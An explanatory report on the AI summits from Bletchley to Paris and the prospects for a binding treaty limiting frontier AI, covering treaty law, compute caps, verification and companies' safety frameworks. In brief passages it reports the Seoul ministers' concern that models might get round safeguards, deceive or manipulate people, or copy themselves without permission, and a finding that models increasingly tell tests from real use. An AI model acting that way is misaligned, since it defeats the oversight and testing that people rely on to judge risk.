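# International AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi and the prospects of a binding AI treaty

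## What a binding limit on AI is and what it would need

Since 2023 governments have held four international summits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI):

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: November 2023
- Seoul, South Korea: May 2024
- Paris, France: February 2025
- New Delhi, India: February 2026

None of the summits produced a binding limit, meaning a restriction on AI development or use that states accept as a legal duty. Proposals for such a limit mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many aim to stop or delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They usually rely on a compute threshold, a cap on the computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

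### Why stopping alone may achieve little

The most demanding proposals start from the fear that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make such a system share human values. A model's behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers set by an automated training process, not on rules that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no other field would tolerate a risk of that size.

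If one accepts this, the obvious response is to stop, but how much time that would gain depends heavily on who stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next country would likely take a couple of years to catch up, by the MIRI estimate. These figures measure how quickly a rival would reach today's frontier, not how far that frontier is from superintelligence, which the MIRI draft concedes is unclear.

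Companies face the same problem. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how AI systems are speeding up their own development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. But a pause by one laboratory, in a passage quoted by the newspaper Dawn, "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. For a pause to be meaningful, Anthropic said, laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and each be able to verify that the others had done so, a condition that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as arms control. This view suits Anthropic's commercial interests,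 since it would lose business by pausing alone, but MIRI, which has no such stake, reaches much the same conclusion.

Some published plans therefore centre on an international deal. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their introduction to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal and not a prediction. Much of the interview concerns how the United States and China could agree to slow down.

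How much law such a deal needs depends on what the two sides want. If each prefers to race whatever the other does, neither will keep a promise to hold back unless there are penalties for breaking it. If each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, both mainly need evidence that the other is keeping its word. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to think that governments are closer to the second case than they suppose. It argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and undermines safety research, while it is doubtful that the winner could dominate the losers. That would reduce the need for penalties, but a government persuaded by the argument would still want to know whether its rival was persuaded too.

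*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a different objection, that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do. Countries have an incentive to share solutions to the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), so even research by one country could make everyone's practices safer. This is a fair point against treating all unilateral action as futile, because safety research, unlike a pause, remains useful when a rival continues development. But the research helps only if it produces solutions before dangerous systems arrive, and MIRI doubts that it will.

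### Declarations, pledges, treaties and protocols

Whether a text is binding depends on whether its parties intend to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) follows the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". "Convention" usually means a formal treaty open to a large number of states.

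At the AI summits, a declaration is a joint text that governments endorse and that creates no legal duty. States do not normally sign and ratify declarations, according to the Department of Justice Canada's glossary. Governments often choose the word to signal that they are only stating aspirations. Some declarations are treaties, however, such as the British–Chinese Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong.

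A voluntary pledge is more specific, since it names something a government or company promises to do, but it too creates no legal duty. Lawyers sometimes call governments' pledges political commitments or soft law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), written for members of the US Congress, notes that non-binding instruments may still create moral and political incentives to comply.

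A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves specific limits to later protocols, which are also binding. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations on substances that deplete it. An AI framework convention might oblige states to report large training runs and fund a common scientific body, and a protocol might add a compute threshold years later. Until then, states would have binding duties on AI but no binding limit on how capable it may become.

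### From a draft to legal force

Negotiators first agree on a text, and the participating states formally adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign the adopted text.

When a treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but is not yet bound to carry it out. The state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state.

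A treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions in its text, typically a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by certain kinds of state. This clause matters a lot for AI. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratify it. Two countries without large data centres could therefore bring it into force, and it would be legally binding without restraining any frontier developer.

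A legally binding treaty also need not be permanent. Finke surveyed the withdrawal and termination terms of earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly regulate how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. None names criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has done so. For an AI agreement, he recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long and the parties would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up.

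In the United States, a treaty needs the Senate's consent. The president submits it, and the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full chamber or take no action. A treaty the committee doesn't act on remains before the Senate from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, to which they may attach reservations. The resolution needs two-thirds of those present, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are there. If it passes, the president may then ratify the treaty. The Senate itself "has no power to ratify treaties", as Arthur Rynearson put it in an interview on the U.S. Senate website.

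Congress may also have to legislate afterwards. Many treaties are not self-executing, so they need a statute before they take effect in domestic law (Mulligan, 2018, *International Law and Agreements*). A treaty that capped what private companies may train would very likely need one.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without going to the Senate for consent. Treaties in the American sense, which need that vote, account for less than 7% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era. Congress has authorised most executive agreements in advance by statute, which takes only the ordinary legislative process. The courts have not resolved whether the Constitution requires a treaty for some subjects. The Senate is therefore a serious obstacle to a binding limit on AI, but perhaps not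 an absolute one.

### Four conditions

No government or international body has laid down a test for what a limit on AI must satisfy. The yardstick here is home-made, drawn from what the treaty proposals ask for:

1. The main powers recognise the danger.
2. They accept a legal duty.
3. The United States and China both take part.
4. Each party can check that the others comply.

Recognition has to go beyond a sentence in a joint text, which governments can agree to easily. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and Finke argues that states accepted international nuclear inspectors, an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they saw the danger as that serious. His own proposal assumes that governments would come to see AI in a similar way. Scher and colleagues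 judge that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defence and strategy, observes that great powers will be reluctant to accept any constraint on a technology when its military advantages are large and uncertain.

Finke concedes that if the parties cannot physically halt each other's AI development, their main reason to comply is the damage to their reputation if they cheat. Breaking a nonbinding pledge also damages a reputation, so the case for a legal duty is less obvious than it seems. Law mainly adds that a party must usually give months of notice before leaving, and that national legislatures can turn the duty into rules that companies have to obey.

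Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two could bring in nearly every other state, while a limit that omitted either one would leave a leading developer unrestricted. The participants' burdens need not be equal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over an American system that can automate most remote work. Monitoring under the resulting agreement applies mostly to the United States, and China might receive a share of the benefits.

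The main technical arguments are about verification, the means by which parties check on each other. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle locate and monitor. But algorithms keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^24/3^5, or about 4 × 10^21, in five years. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore permit steadily more capable systems, while a falling limit would require inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters of chips. For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict some research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. War on the Rocks adds that because AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating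 is hard to detect and governments are unwilling to disclose what they have.

The conditions also depend on each other. By Finke's reasoning, governments that are frightened enough will tolerate intrusive inspections, and reliable inspections would make it less dangerous to accept a legal duty.

### Two routes to a treaty

One route to a binding limit is gradual and involves many governments. They agree on a declaration, later meetings turn its general language into specific commitments, and states eventually write those commitments into law. The summits belong to this route, which has a basis in ordinary diplomatic practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that non-binding instruments can serve as precursors that set out the expected terms of a later agreement. It also mentions academic findings that non-binding instruments have multiplied while binding agreements have declined.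 This is only a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that governments sometimes use soft commitments as a substitute for law.

The other way is for the leading powers to first strike a bargain that suits them both. Other states then join because membership brings benefits or because staying out brings pressure. The MIRI draft works this way: the United States and China are the first members of its governing council, and other countries gain security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions available if needed. This approach depends much more on what Washington and Beijing are prepared to give up than on how many governments take part.

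A bargain between rivals may also have to start small. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their full agreement does not exist, and propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as an incident hotline, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without restraining either side. War on the Rocks cites the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which eventually led to a 1987 agreement on centres for reducing nuclear risk. Those centres were also a means of communication, so the example is better evidence that a hotline can lead to more communication than that it can lead to limits.

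IFP, an American think tank, has recommended using such contacts more deliberately. Under its 2026 plan for managing the automation of AI research, the US government would use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes would build up the technical capacity to verify. These steps would not commit anyone to a limit, but they would leave less work to do if the two governments ever decided they wanted one.

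## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: agreement on catastrophic risk and voluntary pledges

Governments first tried the gradual route to a treaty at Bletchley Park, England, where the British government hosted 27 other countries and the European Union on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The governments agreed on a joint declaration on the first day.

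### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) starts with the benefits of AI for health, education and clean energy, then turns to problems such as bias and privacy. In the fourth paragraph, the signatories warn that the most capable models, known as frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm means misuse, while unintentional harm could come from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where a system does something its makers did not want. The signatories add that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

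James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that both the United States and China agreed to this text. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine also agreed to it. Russia is not among the signatories. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The promises that follow the warning are modest. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, through existing international bodies and further summits. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in their own countries, which could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The signatories also said that governments should consider the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. They held that frontier developers have a particularly strong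 responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The declaration sets no threshold beyond which a model would be too dangerous to build, and it provides no way to check what anyone does. Its only date is a promise to meet again in 2024. It uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not mention human extinction, superintelligence, a pause or military uses of AI. A government could sign it without changing any policy. The declaration is therefore some evidence, though weak, that the main powers recognise the danger.

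### Testing and a scientific report

The practical work began on the second day, in a smaller group without China, one of the two leading AI powers. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU discussed model testing with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

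Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The report is written by independent researchers, with comments on drafts from government nominees, and makes no policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel whose published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. It warned that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

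A report of this kind can give governments a shared set of facts, which any later negotiation would need, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a declaration by leaders, a statement by ministers and a pledge by companies, each with its own signatories.

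The leaders came from the ten countries that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley, plus the EU. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists innovation and inclusivity beside safety as aims of AI governance. It also describes the summits as "a high-level forum to advance discussion", a fairly clear sign that the leaders did not see them as a place to negotiate rules. China Daily (2024) reported that the leaders favoured a risk-based approach to governing AI. An annex agreed by the same group, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), laid the groundwork for a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

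The ministers went further the following day. Where governments at Bletchley had written vaguely of "issues of control", the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, describes how control might be lost. A model might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission. The ministers recognised that such abilities could pose severe risks, as could the ability to give a non-state group meaningful help in acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

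The countries then agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without measures to reduce it. They would also define the capabilities that could create such risks. In its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as the first agreement of its kind between countries.

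The plan mattered because states must agree on which capabilities are too dangerous before they can limit models by capability. But the ministers stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. Their thresholds also described a model's risk without safeguards, so a developer whose model crossed one would need better safeguards but would not necessarily have to stop.

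Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the statement, which set out governments' first plan to define severe AI risk together. China attended the ministerial meetings but was "not part of the agreements", according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign either, while Mexico joined. China's reasons are not in the statement, so its absence does not prove that Beijing objected to thresholds.

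### What the companies promised

The companies' pledge was the most concrete of the three texts. Sixteen developers signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu from China and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates also signed, which the UK government emphasised. Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and Minimax joined later, bringing the total to 20.

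The pledge centres on the safety framework, a company's published statement of which risks it will test for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy archive AGORA, each company undertook to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Results from independent testers and the company's home government could inform the assessment.
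2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds. These include security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
4. Lay down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
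5. Publish a framework covering these points by the Paris summit, in February 2025.

The promise not to develop a model comes closer to a limit on AI than anything governments signed at Bletchley or Seoul. It covers training as well as release, so a company would break it by developing a dangerous model even if it kept the model for internal use.

However, the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk, though it should share more with trusted parties such as its home government. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The pledge creates no inspector or penalty. Tech Monitor reported that Bengio welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

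One omission became important later. The pledge contains no exception for a company whose competitors take fewer precautions.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul pledge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework.

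An early edition of METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from before August 2025, includes eleven policies, one of them a draft from xAI. By December 2025, twelve companies had policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three of the twelve had adopted theirs before or around the time of the Seoul summit, so the pledge can explain at most nine. But the number rose from four to eleven in less than a year, and the pledge's deadline fell in the middle of that period, so the pledge probably prompted at least some companies to publish.

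By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had still not done what they promised. In a later edition of its list, METR names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

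All three Chinese signatories are among the six. Two other major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. METR's early list includes a Carnegie Endowment article on how Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have made promises that mirror those from Seoul, so the Chinese industry did not simply ignore the idea. But foreign governments had no published framework to tell them what a Chinese laboratory would do at a given threshold.

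The most detailed examination of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

- how a company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable
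- how it reduces them
- who makes and checks the decisions

A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment) on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had identified yet.

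The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers call it aspirational, so an 18% median does not mean that the companies ignored four-fifths of what they had promised at Seoul. The researchers also assessed documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company with sparse paperwork would score badly. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

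Companies can also fall short of their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe test results, although its framework included a commitment to share such results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and in August xAI published a final version without the thresholds.

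METR's comparison is a more direct test of the promise to stop than the overall scores. The table shows the scores from Stelling and colleagues alongside whether METR had found, as of December 2025, conditions under which each company would halt development or deployment.

| Company | Overall score | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
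| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | No | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Yes | No |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

Only six of the 20 companies that had signed the pledge had written down conditions for halting both, and some of these conditions were loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and that it was often unclear who had the final say.

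### What became of the promise not to develop

Anthropic was one of the six, and it withdrew its promise before it had to act on it. Its earlier policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops this commitment. The company now recommends measures for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues, as it does in its later essay *When AI builds itself*, that pausing alone would mainly let others take the lead. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or if it had strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk and it needed time to match them. Williams and Freund,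 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was never absolute, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would really pause, but they still think that dropping the promise makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

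This episode is weak evidence against binding limits, because Anthropic's main complaint was that its competitors were under no equivalent obligation, and a treaty that covered them all would remove that complaint. It is much stronger evidence against relying on voluntary promises until a treaty arrives. Companies can be expected to reconsider such promises when the models become more powerful and the promises more expensive, which is when the rest of the world would most want them kept.

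Anthropic also said it made the rewrite because its own capability thresholds had been hard to apply, a problem that treaty negotiators would face too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

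If a developer with full access to its own model cannot tell whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, foreign inspectors will probably struggle too. That is a reason to prefer a compute threshold, which is at least easier to measure. The difficulty also suggests that the ministers at Seoul gave themselves too little time for the task.

The voluntary frameworks did lead to law in one respect. One company introduced the first framework in September 2023, and within little more than two years having one had become a legal duty in two major jurisdictions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the regulator a framework.

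That supports the idea that voluntary commitments can become binding. But these laws apply only within one state and one bloc, and the California law leaves each developer to describe its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### Why small, invited meetings could agree

The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced all of these texts in less than seven months, which is fast for international diplomacy. One reason is that the hosts chose the guests, and twenty-eight countries and the EU can settle a text more easily than nearly 200 UN members can. Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording beforehand.

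Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "national circumstances" also made agreement easier, because each government could interpret the text to fit its existing policy. No government had to ask a parliament for approval or accept inspectors, and the United States and China could both endorse a warning about catastrophe without giving anything up.

The hosts could also match each text to the participants willing to support it. China joined the broad declaration at Bletchley, while a smaller group worked on testing. At Seoul the leaders, ministers and companies each signed something different, so an objection to one text did not delay the others. The companies could make their pledge without waiting for a treaty between their governments, and several already followed the practice it covered. Every company in the Bletchley testing session later signed the pledge.

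China endorsed the general warning at Bletchley in 2023 but not the more specific plan at Seoul in 2024. Two meetings are too few to establish a pattern, and the change may have had more to do with diplomacy than with the plan's content. Because the Seoul statement was not binding, the hosts could publish it without China. It would be harder to leave China out of a treaty that capped frontier AI development.

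## Paris, February 2025: the turn to investment and the American and British refusals

France held the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Seoul participants had expected the companies' frameworks and the ministers' proposals on risk thresholds to be ready by then, but France devoted most of the summit to other subjects. China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

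### What researchers wanted from Paris

Much of the advice researchers published before the Paris summit was about how to organise the summits. Nobody had settled how often they would take place, who would host them or what they were for. In *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Velasco pointed out that there were no public plans for anything after Paris.

She also worried about the widening agenda. Bletchley dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris was to have five workstreams, with safety as part of one. Heads of government and chief executives already have the G7, the G20 and several AI conferences to attend, so they might skip a summit that covered the same subjects. Those who came could not engage deeply with five subjects at once. Velasco wanted a forum that dealt mainly with advanced AI and followed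 the work of the AI safety institutes. It would still include companies, because a meeting of governments alone could not have produced the Seoul pledge.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) made a similar case a week before the summit. Its 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. They wanted to replace what they called an improvised sequence of summits with a more formal structure, including a secretariat that could grow in stages. Their central recommendation was to keep advanced AI as either the only theme or a core track. A core track would let a host add subjects without displacing safety.

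The most specific goals came from Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published by GovAI in January 2025. They wanted Paris to:

1. Secure the future of the series, with a regular schedule, a focused agenda and a transparent way of choosing hosts.
2. Bring in senior officials from both the United States and China.
3. Report progress on the companies' frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, and ideally set new targets.

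Dennis and colleagues considered the second goal critical because no other AI forum had involved both countries from the start. They thought the United Nations was poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers, and China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance.

They were more cautious about the third goal. They wrote that securing the earlier promises might matter more than strengthening them, because large demands could drive away the new American administration. Their list of promises to follow up on omits the ministers' plan for risk thresholds.

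### What France built instead

France wanted the summit to establish scientific foundations, solutions and standards for "more sustainable AI", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* adds the national aim of AI systems that "preserve our sovereignty". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, interprets "action" in the summit's name as a reference to AI adoption.

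The Paris summit was much larger than its predecessors. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries. The five tracks covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Scientific meetings, a cultural weekend and about 100 side events took place around the two official days.

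President Emmanuel Macron also used the summit to raise money, announcing about €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the next few years. He promoted France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for AI across Europe. Industry had pledged €150 billion, and a new Commission initiative was to add €50 billion.

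Dennis and colleagues had expected safety to remain a core part of the "trust" track. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers had effectively removed discussions of risk from the main event. Participating organisations hastily arranged talks on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris, while discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall banners in the main hall that promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

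The official programme also had no place for companies to report on their Seoul pledges. CSIS found that many companies had met the deadline, but none presented its framework on the official stage. They talked about innovation and launched products instead. This was a serious loss because nobody could enforce the pledges, and Paris was the obvious occasion for governments to ask companies in public what their thresholds were, or why some had published nothing.

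### What the statement contains

The final text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
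- using AI to improve work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

The signatories also welcomed a platform and incubator for public interest AI, launched by a group of founding members, which would support shared data, open models and technical help for countries that lack them. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, in which the International Energy Agency would take part, and a network of other observatories that would study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the United Nations.

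The fifth of the statement's six paragraphs covers safety in three sentences. The signatories declare that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or misleading material, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The signatories do not mention frontier models, loss of control, biological weapons or the Seoul thresholds. The statement builds on the earlier declarations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, but on extreme risk it does little more than acknowledge them.

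The statement also does not create legal duties or limit AI development. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) lists it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. All the delegations had voted to endorse it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so most of the negotiating was probably over by then. The statement applies only to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, according to a note at the head of the text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

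The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 signatories. Either figure is about twice Bletchley's total. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 22 are on the Canadian list. The six missing are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

### Why the United States refused

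Washington did not immediately explain its decision, as Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* noted at the time. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), which never mentioned the statement. Vance made his view of limits on AI clear in the speech, but we have to guess at some of his reasons for rejecting the statement.

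Vance opened by telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and not about AI safety. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard".
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI must be free from ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would make sure that AI created jobs.

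He directed much of his criticism at European internet law. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and to the EU's data protection rules, which he said burdened smaller firms. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Three of Vance's arguments bear on a binding limit. He said that restricting AI development now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He was suspicious of established companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules might protect them from competitors. He also promised that the United States would build the most powerful systems itself and deny adversaries access to dangerous AI capabilities. He warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", and seems to have had China in mind, though he did not name it.

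The argument that regulation favors established companies is a fair objection to rules that are expensive to follow, since a large firm can afford more lawyers than a start-up. It is weaker against a compute threshold, which would restrict the biggest developers first and leave small ones alone. The argument about adversaries is a greater obstacle to a treaty, because a limit on frontier AI needs China as a party.

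Vance did leave some room for agreement. He called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it, and conceded near the end of his speech that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". But he wanted to move the conversation from safety to opportunity, as Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the next summit, confirmed in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

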